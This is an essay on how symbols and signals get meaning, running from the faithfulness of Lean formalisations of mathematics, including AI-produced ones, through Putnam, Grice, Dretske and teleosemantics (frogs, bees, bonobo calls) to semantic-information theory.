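Error rates depend heavily on who writes the statements and who has already checked them. *Lean-GAP* (2026) reports that in FormalMATH, a collection of problems translated into Lean by language models, 60.7% of the translations that Lean accepted as well-formed failed a later check of their meaning. A pilot study in *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of one leading translation system's statements in graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the originals. In *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 statements largely from research mathematics, people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. An audit of 100 of its statements still found 14 that did not match their source, though only 3 of these weakened the claim, while 4 were impossible to prove and 7 had shifted slightly without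 becoming easier.

By the time of the paper, contributors to *Formal Conjectures* had corrected 291 mismatches. Almost half misrepresented the source, for instance by leaving out a condition. About a third came from overlooking some convention in Lean. One contributor defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring every coefficient to be odd. In Lean a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of $x$, and those above its degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial could meet the definition.

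A mismatch can also arise without any mistake in the formula. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture about algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that Lean had checked the code could easily have concluded that it had checked the main theorem.

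People need to read only the goal of a formal proof and the definitions the goal uses. When the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. The models wrote the rest, about 13 million lines, including thousands of intermediate statements. Nobody has to check whether those statements match anything in English, because the kernel checks that they lead to the goal. The definitions needed for Fermat's theorem cover little more than addition and powers, but other theorems can depend on many more. Another company, Axiom, has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of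 the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

Researchers have tried to automate the checking of formal translations. For *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), five mathematicians reviewed formal versions of theorems, which then served as references. A program judges a new translation by trying to prove in Lean that it is equivalent to the reference. This works well for catching differences between two formulas, but it can't establish that the reference means what the original author meant, which is why the mathematicians had to review the references first.

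### When the formula is clearer than the prose

The judgement that a formal statement misses its meaning sounds like a point in favour of natural language, as if the English version were the standard. In several cases the English version was at fault. One of the problems in *Formal Conjectures* comes from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. Problem 728, as people had recorded it, asked whether for given positive $\varepsilon$ and $C$ there are whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$, with $a$ and $b$ both greater than $\varepsilon n$, such that

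$$a!\,b! \ \text{ divides } \ n!\,(a+b-n)! \quad\text{and}\quad a+b > n + C\log n.$$

For any $\varepsilon$ below 1, setting $a = b = n$ gives a trivial answer. Both sides of the division are then $n!\,n!$, and $2n$ is greater than $n + C\log n$ for large enough $n$. The corrected version requires $\varepsilon$ to be small and adds the upper bound $a+b < n + C'\log n$, for a larger constant $C'$. This rules out the trivial answer and makes the problem nontrivial.

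Problem 978 went through a similar revision. It asked whether a polynomial $f$ of degree $k$ takes infinitely many values that are free of $(k-2)$th powers, meaning that they are not divisible by $p^{k-2}$ for any prime $p$. Several attempts to state this in Lean showed that the question needed extra conditions. One is that no single prime $p$ has $p^{k-2}$ dividing every value of $f$, since otherwise the answer is obviously no. Mathematicians reading the English may supply such conditions without noticing, but they have to write them down in a formal language.

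Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a clear mistake in the English statement of another problem. The statement gave the whole-number solutions of $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$ by the formula $x + u\sqrt3 = (2+\sqrt3)^m$, with $u = y - 2x$. The solution $x = 0$, $y = 1$ has $u = 1$, so the left side is $\sqrt3$, which is not a power of $2+\sqrt3$. The left side should be $u + x\sqrt3$, which equals 1 for this solution and matches the right side when $m = 0$.

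These corrections came from mathematicians' understanding of what the problems were for, not from the English text, which was what people corrected. That understanding may depend on language, which is partly a question for psychology and brain research. But the corrections count against a simple version of the view that formulas get their meaning from English sentences. Even the phrase "natural number" has no single meaning in English, because some mathematicians count 0 as one and others don't, whereas Lean's definition includes 0.

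### Fixing what a symbol stands for

A defender of natural language can accept all this and still point out that people chose Lean's conventions, and mostly discussed them in English. The defender can add that formal relations between sentences never determine what the symbols stand for. Suppose that $a$ is a lantern, $b$ is a bell, $W$ means "wet", and only the lantern is wet. Then $W(a)$ is true and $W(b)$ is false. Now let $a$ name the bell and $b$ the lantern, and let $W$ mean "dry". $W(a)$ is still true, because the bell is dry, and $W(b)$ is false. Every other sentence of the language keeps its truth value too. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that one can do this for any interpreted language, however rich, by swapping the objects and adjusting the predicates to match.

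Putnam's argument also applies to English. No list of true English sentences, however long, determines by itself that "lantern" refers to lanterns. If the word does refer to them, something besides sentences must connect the two, presumably largely people's dealings with lanterns. Anyone who holds that meaning needs a natural language then has to explain why only words can have such a connection. A symbol on a moisture detector's panel seems to have one too, although a person may have designed the panel.

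Mathematics is a special case because its objects are not physical. The relations between mathematical objects may be all there is to know about them. If so, the theorems people prove about a symbol largely fix its meaning. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* rely on this when they test a definition by proving simple facts about it. For example, a definition of the density of a set of numbers is wrong if it doesn't give the even numbers a density of one half. Buzzard makes a similar point about the classification of finite simple groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the formal statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a missing or wrongly defined group would probably have made the theorem false. People still have to decide which simple facts a definition should satisfy, but a wrong definition can then fail a test that nobody expected it to fail, and mathematicians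 can discover from the formal system that they had not said what they meant.

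## Meaning in signals and biological functions

If people's dealings with lanterns help connect the word "lantern" to lanterns, signs outside language might also get their meanings from dealings with the world. Many philosophers and biologists think some signs did so long before anyone spoke. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. On this view, the slap means danger even though beavers can't put that into words.

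### Smoke and bus bells

In his 1957 article "Meaning", the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two senses of the word "mean". A child's spots can't mean measles if the child doesn't have measles, and Grice called this natural meaning. Three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor rang by mistake and half the seats are empty. Grice called this non-natural meaning, and words have it too.

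Grice explained non-natural meaning in terms of people's intentions. Roughly, someone means something by an act if they intend an audience to form a belief, partly by recognising that intention. When Robert Newman held up two lanterns, he wanted Colonel Conant to believe that the British had left by water, and to believe it because he could see that somebody was signalling. A beaver presumably has no intentions about what other beavers will recognise. Yet it can slap the water when there is no danger, and most people would call that a false alarm. Anyone who thinks the slap has meaning therefore has to explain how a sign can be wrong when nobody intends to say anything by it.

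### Information that cannot be false

Fred Dretske, who held that information existed before any organism used it, gave an exact definition in 1981. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1,$$

where $k$ is what the receiver already knows. So the signal has to make certain something that was uncertain before. Suppose the steeple shows the wrong number of lanterns one night in a hundred. The lanterns still carry 0.92 bits about the route by Shannon's measure. But two lanterns make it only 99% likely that the British left by water, so by Dretske's definition they don't carry that information at all.

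Dretske was this strict because small chances of error accumulate. If a message passes through a chain of 100 people and each link works 99% of the time, the chance that every link works is only about 37%. Under a definition that accepted 99%, each person would count as getting the information from the one before, although the last person might well have the wrong message.

However, a signal that carries information in this sense is never wrong, because if the probability is 1, then $s$ is $F$ whenever the signal occurs. Suppose a person's thought CAT usually occurs when a cat is nearby, but small dogs sometimes cause it on dark evenings. CAT then carries, at best, the information that there is a cat or a small dog. If its meaning were the information it carries, someone who mistook a small dog for a cat would be thinking, correctly, "cat or small dog". Philosophers call this the disjunction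 problem.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor's solution was that dogs cause CAT thoughts only because cats do. If cats didn't cause such thoughts, dogs wouldn't either, but cats would still cause them if dogs didn't. This gives the right answer for cats and dogs, but it doesn't explain why one cause depends on the other in this way.

Dretske's solution was to bring in biological functions. Some bacteria live in ocean-floor sediment and die in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and so steer them downwards. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them up to their death, which looks like an error in their sense of direction. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, Dretske saw that the magnets' function can be described in two ways. If their function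 is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, they indicated it wrongly, but if it is to indicate the local magnetic field, they did so perfectly and the experimenter merely changed the field.

In 1986 Dretske concluded that a creature can represent something definite only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. Such learning means there is no fixed list of intermediate signals, such as magnetic fields, that the creature might be representing instead. The requirement seems too strong, because it implies that a sense an animal is born with could never mislead it.

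### What the users of a sign need

A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it is too damaged to pump. Most philosophers who base meaning on function explain this by the heart's evolutionary history. Hearts exist today because ancestral hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is what a failing heart is supposed to do. Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a sign's content depends on the function it acquired through selection or learning. These theories use the same idea to explain how a sign can be wrong.

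The American philosopher Ruth Millikan developed the best-known version. She describes every sign as passing from a producer to a consumer, and holds that evolution or learning has adapted the two to cooperate. To find out what a beaver's slap means, one would proceed as follows:

1. Identify the consumers, which are the nearby beavers that dive.
2. Look at the past occasions on which diving helped beavers survive, and so helped to preserve the habit.
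3. Ask what the slaps had to match on those occasions for diving to help in the usual way.

A beaver's tail slap means danger at the place and time of the slap. If a beaver slaps when there is no danger, the slap still means danger, and the other beavers waste their energy.

Millikan's theory doesn't require the slap to be reliable. Suppose that a needless dive uses 1 unit of a beaver's energy, and that a dive in real danger is worth 50 units on average. Diving is then better than ignoring the slap as long as more than one slap in 50 is genuine. Beavers that dive would therefore do better than beavers that ignore the slaps even if nine slaps in ten were false alarms. Under Dretske's definition, such slaps would carry no information about danger.

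The slaps also form a system, since a slap at a different place means danger at a different place. Millikan uses the term "mapping rule" for the rule that pairs each sign with a state of the world, and she extends the idea to sentences. Replacing "Fred" with "Ginger" in a sentence systematically changes which individual the sentence is about, just as changing the place of a slap changes which place it marks as dangerous.

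In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau gives a similar account of vervet monkey alarm calls, which Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler described in 1980. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. Papineau takes the truth condition of each call to be the circumstance in which the response would help the monkey survive, which is the presence of a leopard for the first call, an eagle for the second and a snake for the third.

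### The frog's mistake

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Usually it catches a fly, but it also snaps at pellets that an experimenter throws past it. Philosophers have argued for decades about what the state of the frog's visual system represents, because the answer determines whether the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet.

Millikan's answer is frog food. The tongue mechanism survived because it fed frogs, and it fed them only when there was food where the tongue went. Karen Neander argued that the content is something small, dark and moving. In her view, evolution can select a visual system only for responding to things that affect it, and a frog's eyes are not sensitive to whether something is nutritious. Manolo Martínez argued for something closer to "fly", because it is the kind of animal that explains why smallness, darkness, movement and nourishment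 so often go together. The three views differ about what counts as an error:

| Content of the frog's state | Snapping at a pellet | Snapping at an edible beetle |
|---|---|---|
| Frog food | mistake | correct |
| Fly | mistake | mistake |
| Small, dark, moving thing | correct | correct |

Neander can still explain some errors. Frogs with damage to a part of the brain called the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own limbs. These are not small moving things, so the frog's state is false on her account, as it is on the other two.

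Critics have objected that Millikan's view leads to absurdly detailed contents. A fly feeds a frog only if the fly isn't infected and no crow is waiting nearby, so perhaps the frog represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replied that the state could have that content only if the frog's visual system picked up signs of infection or crows, and it doesn't. This brings her closer to Neander, since it makes content depend partly on what the frog can detect.

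Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation makes some of them enjoy seeing red. These kimu climb a hill every morning to look at the red sunrise, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory the new brain state means something like "fewer snorf this way", and she accepts this result. On Neander's theory it means "red", which predicts where a kimu will go, even if that is towards a red flag planted among the snorf. Millikan's answer explains why kimu have the habit. The two theories may therefore suit different purposes, and psychologists who want to explain how an animal sees will usually need Neander's.

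No answer to the frog problem has won general agreement, as *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* acknowledges before proposing another. Donald Davidson drew a sceptical conclusion from a similar uncertainty about whether a dog believes that a cat went up the tree or up the maple. But a belief or signal can have content even if that content is vague. Daniel Dennett saw no problem in the uncertainty about the frog, and Karl Bergman has compared it to ordinary vagueness. People can't say exactly how many grains make a heap, yet anyone who calls a single grain a heap is wrong. Similarly, on all three accounts, a frog that snaps at a hand has got something wrong.

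### A code that nobody agreed on

Paul Revere gave the lanterns their meaning by talking to Conant. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis studied how signals could have a conventional meaning, and Brian Skyrms later showed how such a convention could arise without discussion.

Suppose that troops are equally likely to go by land or by water. A lookout can see which route they take, but a rider on the other shore sees only the steeple. The lookout shows one lantern or two there, and the rider prepares for land or for water. Both gain only if the preparation fits the route. The lookout has four possible policies: one lantern for land and two for water, the reverse, always one, or always two. The rider has four corresponding policies, so there are 16 combinations. The rider is always right in two of them, always wrong in two, and right half the time in the other twelve. The two perfect combinations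 are the code that Revere and Conant agreed on and its reverse.

Now suppose that the two have never met and don't plan ahead, but repeat whatever has worked. Skyrms models such habits with urns. The lookout has one urn for each route, each containing a ball marked "one lantern" and a ball marked "two lanterns". The rider has one urn for each signal, each containing a ball marked "land" and a ball marked "water". Every night each draws a ball at random from the right urn, does what it says and puts it back. If the preparation fits the route, each adds another ball of the kind just drawn. The first three nights might go like this:

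| Night | Route | Lanterns | Preparation | Balls added | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | water | two | land | none | 50% |
| 2 | water | two | water | "two" to the lookout's water urn, "water" to the rider's two-lantern urn | 51% |
| 3 | land | one | land | "one" to the lookout's land urn, "land" to the rider's one-lantern urn | 56% |

After night 3, each urn holds two balls of one kind and one of the other. The pair succeed if both draw the more common kind or both draw the rarer kind, so their chance of success is $(2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2 = 5/9$, or about 56%. After nine more successes of the same kind for each route, the chance would be $(11/12)^2 + (1/12)^2$, or about 85%. The information in the lanterns grows as the habits strengthen, from nothing at the start to about 0.08 bits after the third night and 0.59 bits after the nine further successes for each route.

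If the lucky draws had paired water with one lantern, the opposite code would have developed. Skyrms and three co-authors proved in 2009 that with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, learners of this kind end up with one of the two perfect codes with probability 1.

Other versions of the game are less reliable. If the troops nearly always go by water, the rider may learn to prepare for water whatever the steeple shows. With three or more states, the pair can get stuck using one signal for two of them. The model assumes that both players gain from the same outcome and can already tell land from water and one lantern from two. So it explains how a sign becomes connected with a state that a creature can detect, but not how the creature came to detect it.

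Teleosemantics can add an account of error to the model. Suppose the code is well established, the troops leave by water, and the lookout draws the rare ball and shows one lantern. The habit of preparing for the land route on seeing one lantern grew because it succeeded when the troops did go by land. On Millikan's theory, one lantern therefore means land, and this signal is false. Nobody had to explain the code in words, and neither player needed the intentions that Grice described.

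### The bee dance

Honeybees have a far richer code than the lookout and the rider. A forager that has found good food returns to the hive and dances on the comb. She runs in a roughly straight line while waggling her body, then circles back and repeats the run. The Austrian biologist Karl von Frisch worked out the code in the 1940s.

The angle of the run gives the direction of the food. Outside, bees measure direction from the point on the horizon directly below the sun. Inside the dark hive, straight up on the comb stands for the direction of the sun, as *Machine learning reveals the waggle drift's role in the honey bee dance* explains. If the food lies 40 degrees to the right of the sun, the dancer runs 40 degrees to the right of vertical. If the sun then moves 30 degrees towards the food, a dance for the same flowers points 10 degrees to the right.

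The duration of the run indicates the distance. The review *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* reports that duration increases roughly linearly with distance, from under 100 metres to more than a kilometre. The rate varies with the surroundings, so runs of the same duration can indicate different distances in different landscapes. At one site in Germany, each waggle corresponded to between 60 and 80 metres.

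Biologists can read the waggle dance, but that doesn't show that bees do. For *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance* (2005), Riley, Greggers and colleagues tracked recruited bees with harmonic radar, which detects a tiny transponder on a bee's back. In another experiment, a robot inside a hive performed the dance for a flight that the experimenters had chosen, and radar confirmed that live bees used the dance to adjust their course.

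In *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025) separated the dance's instructions from the location of the food. They trained five to eight bees to fly north along a gravel road to a feeder, and caught experienced foragers that had followed these bees' dances but had never been to the feeder. They released some at the hive, some on a similar gravel road elsewhere, and some at the edge of a meadow. All 21 bees released at the hive began with the kind of straight flight the dance indicates. So did 19 of the 24 released on the other road and 12 of the 21 released at the meadow, although there was no feeder where the flights from these two sites led. None of the bees landed at the real feeder, which had no scent or coloured mark.

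Wang and colleagues also concluded that recruits expect to find the landscape the dancer saw, although the dance gives only a direction and a distance. Bees released on the other road searched along it, while bees released at the meadow mostly searched near their release point. Control data were evidence against a general preference for roads. The searches support the conclusion well, but the straight flights support it less because the difference between 19 of 24 and 12 of 21 was not statistically significant. If the conclusion is right, a recruit combines the dance with its own memory of the area, much as Conant used his knowledge of the countryside to work out what two lanterns implied.

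Recruits also rely on scent and on other bees, according to *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, so the dance is less exact than early accounts suggested. UC San Diego's *Bee Dancing is Better with the Right Audience* (2026) describes experiments in which bees danced less precisely when few bees followed them, because they moved around looking for an audience.

The dance still has content by Millikan's standard. The bees that follow it find food in the usual way only if there is food at the indicated place, so a dance for a feeder that somebody has just removed is false. Bees can also follow a dance for a place that no bee has danced about before, because the rule covers any direction and a wide range of distances. The dance is hard to reconcile with Emanuel Diamant's thesis that only natural language can represent semantic information. But it is a narrow code, and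 bees cannot use it to ask a question or to say that there is no food to the north.

### Combined calls

The meaning of a human sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine, a property called compositionality. Linguists call it trivial when the whole amounts to the sum of its parts, as in "black elephant", which describes something that is black and an elephant. It is non-trivial in "small elephant", because "small" here means small for an elephant.

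In April 2025, Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend reported in *Science* that wild bonobos use both kinds. They recorded bonobos for several months and noted the circumstances of each call, such as what the caller was doing, what happened around it and what the others did next. They collected 735 observations from 30 bonobos and marked each of 336 features as present or absent. They recorded seven types of single call and 19 combinations, which they defined as two calls within two seconds of each other.

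A statistical method then placed every observation on a map, with calls made in similar circumstances close together. The team took the average position of each type of call as its meaning and checked whether each combination lay where its parts predicted. They identified four compositional combinations, three of them non-trivial. One joins a high hoot, which they interpret as "pay attention to me", to a low hoot, "I am excited". The combination seems to mean that the caller is in distress. In the University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls* (2025), Townsend concludes that our ancestors were already using compositionality extensively at least 7 million years ago.

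Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, tested the method on data with no meaning in it. They replaced all the features with random ones 10,000 times, and the method still found at least one significant result in 34.5% of cases. When they also kept the gaps in the original records, it did so in 84.3%. A sound test would do so in about 5%. They then shuffled the labels of the calls in the real data. In 26% of the shuffled versions, the calls were at least as well separated as in the original, so the separation could easily be due to chance.

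The 34.5% and 84.3% figures may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Wartel and colleagues counted any single significant comparison, whereas the claim about bonobos rested on particular patterns. The shuffling test is more damaging, but it covers all 26 types of call at once, so if it proved that the calls have no distinct meanings, it would prove this for single calls too. More probably, 735 observations are too few for so many features, with each combination appearing only 5 to 18 times. The study therefore doesn't establish compositionality in bonobos, but the reanalysis doesn't rule it out. *Utterance evolution*, a 2026 review published before the reanalysis, accepted that chimpanzees and bonobos combine calls to change their meaning.

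Playing recorded calls to animals gives more direct evidence because it shows how receivers respond. Clay and Zuberbühler (2011), in *Bonobos Extract Meaning from Call Sequences*, taught four captive bonobos to find kiwi, their preferred food, in one place and apples in another. They then played them sequences of four calls that a familiar bonobo had made on finding one food or the other. The listeners searched more in the place that matched the sequence. Four animals is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the calls guide behaviour towards particular foods.

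Klinedinst (2025) points out in *Compositionality in human and animal communication* that an animal could respond reliably to a combination without applying a rule, by memorising the combination as a unit. People show that they use rules by understanding phrases they have never heard. If someone coins the word "grimmer" for a kind of worker, English speakers know at once what a bad grimmer is. Klinedinst notes that nobody has found a general rule covering the four bonobo combinations.

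An experiment with Japanese tits came closer to such a test. These birds join an alert call to a recruiting call, and others respond by mobbing a predator. Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues replaced the recruiting call with that of the willow tit, a species that lives alongside Japanese tits. The Japanese tits responded to this artificial mixture as if it were their own mobbing call. But European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of an American species they have never met, so tits may recognise some sounds without learning them. Klinedinst suggests repeating the experiment with Japanese tits that have never lived near willow tits.

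These doubts are about whether animals have something like grammar. A single alarm call can have content without grammar, just as two lanterns did.

### Whether a function is enough

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that correlation and function are enough for content, even in the simplest signals. A failing heart does its job badly, but it doesn't represent anything falsely, and they see no reason to treat a frog's visual system differently. They call the difficulty of explaining how correlation could produce content the Hard Problem of Content. In *Evolving Enactivism*, they avoid this problem by holding that basic minds have no content. Evolution has directed the frog at certain things in its surroundings, and its responses can succeed or fail, but it doesn't represent those things as being one way or another. On their view, content arises only with social practices such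 as those of language users. This gives Davidson's conclusion about animals some support on different grounds.

Mann and Pain, in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, find two demands in the objection, one of which is that a theory should explain how a state can be true or false. They think teleosemantics meets this demand because it relies not only on correlation but also on functions that depend on a match with the world. A heart can pump blood without matching anything, but a beaver's dive helps in the usual way only if the tail slap that prompted it matches a danger at that place and time.

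The other demand comes from human belief. Someone can believe that Iggy Pop sang in the Stooges without believing that James Osterberg did, although they are the same man. A theory based on selection has trouble with such distinctions, because whatever helped an animal catch flies did so however the flies are described. Mann and Pain answer that teleosemantics doesn't have to explain this. That seems fair for frogs, but a complete theory of human thought would still have to explain it. In *The Hard Problem Of Content*, Miłkowski (2015) adds that Hutto and Myin apply a stricter standard to animal minds than to language. If correlation and function can't produce content in a frog, it is not clear how a social practice among creatures like the frog could produce it.

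In a 2018 book, Nicholas Shea asks what content helps to explain. On his theory, a system represents things if it meets three conditions. First, it produces some result robustly, in response to different inputs and in varying circumstances. Second, that result has been stabilised by natural selection, learning or its contribution to survival. Third, the system works through internal parts that correlate with its surroundings or share their structure. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails the first condition, but one that also responds to light barely meets it.

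One could use this idea to ask why some recruited bees find food and others don't. The overall correlation between dances and flowers is the same for both groups, so it can't explain the difference. The groups differ in whether the dance they followed was correct. Hutto and Myin could reply that it is enough to say whether the food was there, but this leaves out why the bees looked in that place, which depends on how the dance relates to places. Some critics still think Shea's conditions are too easy to meet, as the plant example suggests, and others doubt that talk of content explains anything that a description of the mechanism would not.

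Teleosemantics has a stranger consequence because it ties meaning to history. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" would talk and argue as Davidson did, but would have no ancestors and would have learned nothing. By most versions of the theory, his brain states would therefore have no content. Millikan and Neander accept this, and compare the contrary intuition to the old belief that something could be water without being H₂O. Others find it incredible that an exact copy of a thinking person would have no thoughts, and some of them look for a definition of function, or of meaning itself, that depends on what a system is doing now.

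## Meaning defined as the information a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert have proposed that a correlation between a system and its surroundings is meaningful if the system would be less able to keep existing without it. Because this definition depends only on what a system does now, it would treat Davidson's Swampman like anybody else. It doesn't mention language, and it applies to rocks as well as people.

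### The bacterium and its food

The physicist Carlo Rovelli published a simple version of the idea, drawing on a model that Kolchinsky and Wolpert had presented at a conference. Rovelli (2016), in *Meaning = Information + Evolution*, starts by counting possibilities. Suppose one thing can be in $N_A$ states and another in $N_B$, but only $N_{AB}$ of the combinations can occur. The information that each has about the other is then

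$$S = \log_2(N_A \times N_B) - \log_2 N_{AB}.$$

Each end of a compass needle can be a north or a south pole. If the ends were independent, four combinations would be possible, but they are always opposite, so only two can occur. Each end therefore has $2 - 1 = 1$ bit of information about the other. Correlations like this are common, and most of them mean nothing to anyone.

Rovelli picks out the meaningful ones by asking what would happen if the correlation disappeared. He imagines a bacterium with food to its left or its right, and an internal state that makes it swim one way or the other. Let $P$ be the probability that it dies when its internal state matches the side the food is on, and $\tilde P$ the probability when the two vary independently. The "significance" of the correlation is

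$$M = \tilde P - P.$$

Suppose a bacterium that reaches food has a 10% chance of dying, and one that misses it has a 50% chance. With the correlation, the bacterium always reaches the food, so $P = 0.1$. Without it, the bacterium goes the wrong way half the time, so $\tilde P = 0.3$ and $M = 0.2$. If food were plentiful on both sides, $M$ would be zero. Rovelli would still call the correlation indirectly meaningful, because it could help the bacterium in a harder situation.

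He also uses the definition to explain what makes a physical event a signal. A phone's ring is a signal because a beep or a vibration could replace it, and because it correlates with something that matters to the person who hears it.

Rovelli presents this as only the first link in a chain from physics to human meaning. In his later *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), he compares the bacterium to someone who reads about a good restaurant on a phone and drives there. The person's case is far more complicated, but in both cases something inside the creature correlates with where the food is, and evolution helps to explain why the creature wants it.

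### Scrambling the correlations

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turned the idea into a general procedure:

1. Divide the world into a system $X$ and its environment $Y$, such as a bird and its forest.
2. Choose a timescale $\tau$, such as a year.
3. Choose a starting distribution, which says how often each state of the system occurs together with each state of the environment.
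4. Choose a viability function $V$, a measure of how well the system keeps itself in existence.
5. Scramble some of the starting correlation, let the system and environment run until time $\tau$, and compare the viability with what it would have been without the scrambling.

For step 4 they chose the negative of the system's entropy:

$$V = \sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the system is in state $x$ at time $\tau$. A living thing has to stay within a tiny fraction of the arrangements that its atoms could take. For the bacterium *E. coli*, one estimate is that all the possible arrangements outnumber the living ones by a factor of about $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$. A system whose probability spreads over many arrangements is therefore almost certainly dead.

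The simplest scrambling destroys the whole correlation by pairing states of the system and states of the environment at random. The resulting loss of viability is what Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the value of the information:

$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}.$$

This shows whether the information matters, but not which part of it. Imagine an animal that knows which of two places has food and also has 1,000 bits of information about things that never affect it. Only 1 of its 1,001 bits helps it survive. To isolate that bit, Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider partial scramblings. A function $\phi$ lumps some states of the environment together, so that the system can no longer tell them apart. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information that leaves viability as it was:

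$$I_{\text{sem}} = \min_{\phi}\, I_\phi(X;Y) \quad\text{such that}\quad V_\phi = V_{\text{actual}}.$$

Their worked example has an agent in a row of five places, with food equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts at place 3, in the middle, with exact information about where the food is. This information amounts to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. The agent moves towards the food and eats once it is within one place, but starves if it hasn't eaten after five steps.

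Some of this is useless. If the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the agent can already reach it, so it doesn't matter which of the three it is. Lumping these together leaves three cases, with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and the information is

$$\tfrac15\log_2 5 + \tfrac35\log_2\tfrac53 + \tfrac15\log_2 5 \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}.$$

Any more lumping would cause some agents to starve, so 1.37 bits is the amount of semantic information.

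The value of the information is about 22.1 bits. An agent that heads for a place at random starves in 6 of the 25 equally likely combinations of food and target. The model gives a dead agent 100 bits more entropy than a living one, because there are many more ways of being dead, and this assumption accounts for most of the loss. If the difference were 200 bits, the value would be roughly twice as high, but the agent would still have 1.37 bits of semantic information.

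The theory also defines the meaning, or content, of each state of the agent as the probabilities that state gives to states of the environment once the useless correlations are removed. An agent heading for place 2 and one heading for place 4 therefore have the same content, that the food is at 2, 3 or 4 with a probability of one third each. This is strange, since the two agents walk in opposite directions.

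### A rock, a hurricane and a bird

Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply the procedure to rocks and hurricanes, among other systems. Rocks swapped between fields would be no more likely to crumble into dust within a year, so a rock's information about its field has almost no value. A hurricane is more like a living thing, because it keeps its structure only while energy flows through it from warm sea to cold air. But hurricanes moved to other warm seas under cold air would be much the same an hour later, so their information about their surroundings also has little value.

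Some birds, by contrast, hide food and remember where. If someone moved them to random forests, they wouldn't find their food, and more of them would die within the year. Their memories therefore contain semantic information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a high level of semantic information is necessary for life, though perhaps not sufficient.

The bird's information is already in its memory at the start, while a bacterium following a trail of nutrients keeps acquiring more. For such cases they scramble the *transfer entropy*, which measures how much the environment's present state says about the system's next state, beyond what the system's own present state says:

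$$T = I(Y_t; X_{t+1} \mid X_t).$$

Transfer entropy, unlike mutual information, depends on direction, so its value from the food to the bacterium can differ from its value in the opposite direction.

Information can help a system gain far more energy than it takes to acquire. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger with a million joules of energy in one of two places, and a searcher with time to look in only one. Acquiring the one bit needed to find it generally takes at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy, the same tiny amount as Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. Without that bit, the searcher gets half a million joules less on average.

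### A forager with a faulty sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to a simulated forager. The forager moves at a constant speed over a square, burning fuel, while units of food appear at random places and later decay. It detects food within a distance $R$ and picks up any food within a smaller distance $r$. It travels in a straight line until it detects food, turns towards it, and keeps going until it has eaten something. It dies when its fuel runs out, and the paper measures viability by the forager's average lifetime.

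They scrambled the information by making the sensor less accurate. At noise level $\eta$, the forager sets off in a random direction within an angle of $\pi\eta$ on either side of the right one. At $\eta = 0$ it always heads straight for the food, and at $\eta = 1$ it could go anywhere. Each detection transfers

$$T = \log_2\frac{1}{\eta}$$

bits of information, so a sensor that only narrows the direction to a quarter of the circle transfers 2 bits. The group simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels.

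Lifetimes hardly changed until the noise reached a threshold, and then fell steeply. The threshold follows from geometry. A forager that starts a distance $R$ from the food and sets off at an angle $\theta$ from the right direction passes the food at a distance of $R\sin\theta$. It picks the food up only if this is no more than $r$. The largest harmless noise level is therefore

$$\eta_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{R}.$$

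If the forager can pick up food at half the distance at which it can detect it, its heading can be off by up to 30 degrees either way and it will still reach the food. It therefore needs to know the direction only to within a sixth of the circle, which takes $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits. The threshold was the same at all six speeds the group tried and for three other ways of searching, including a random walk.

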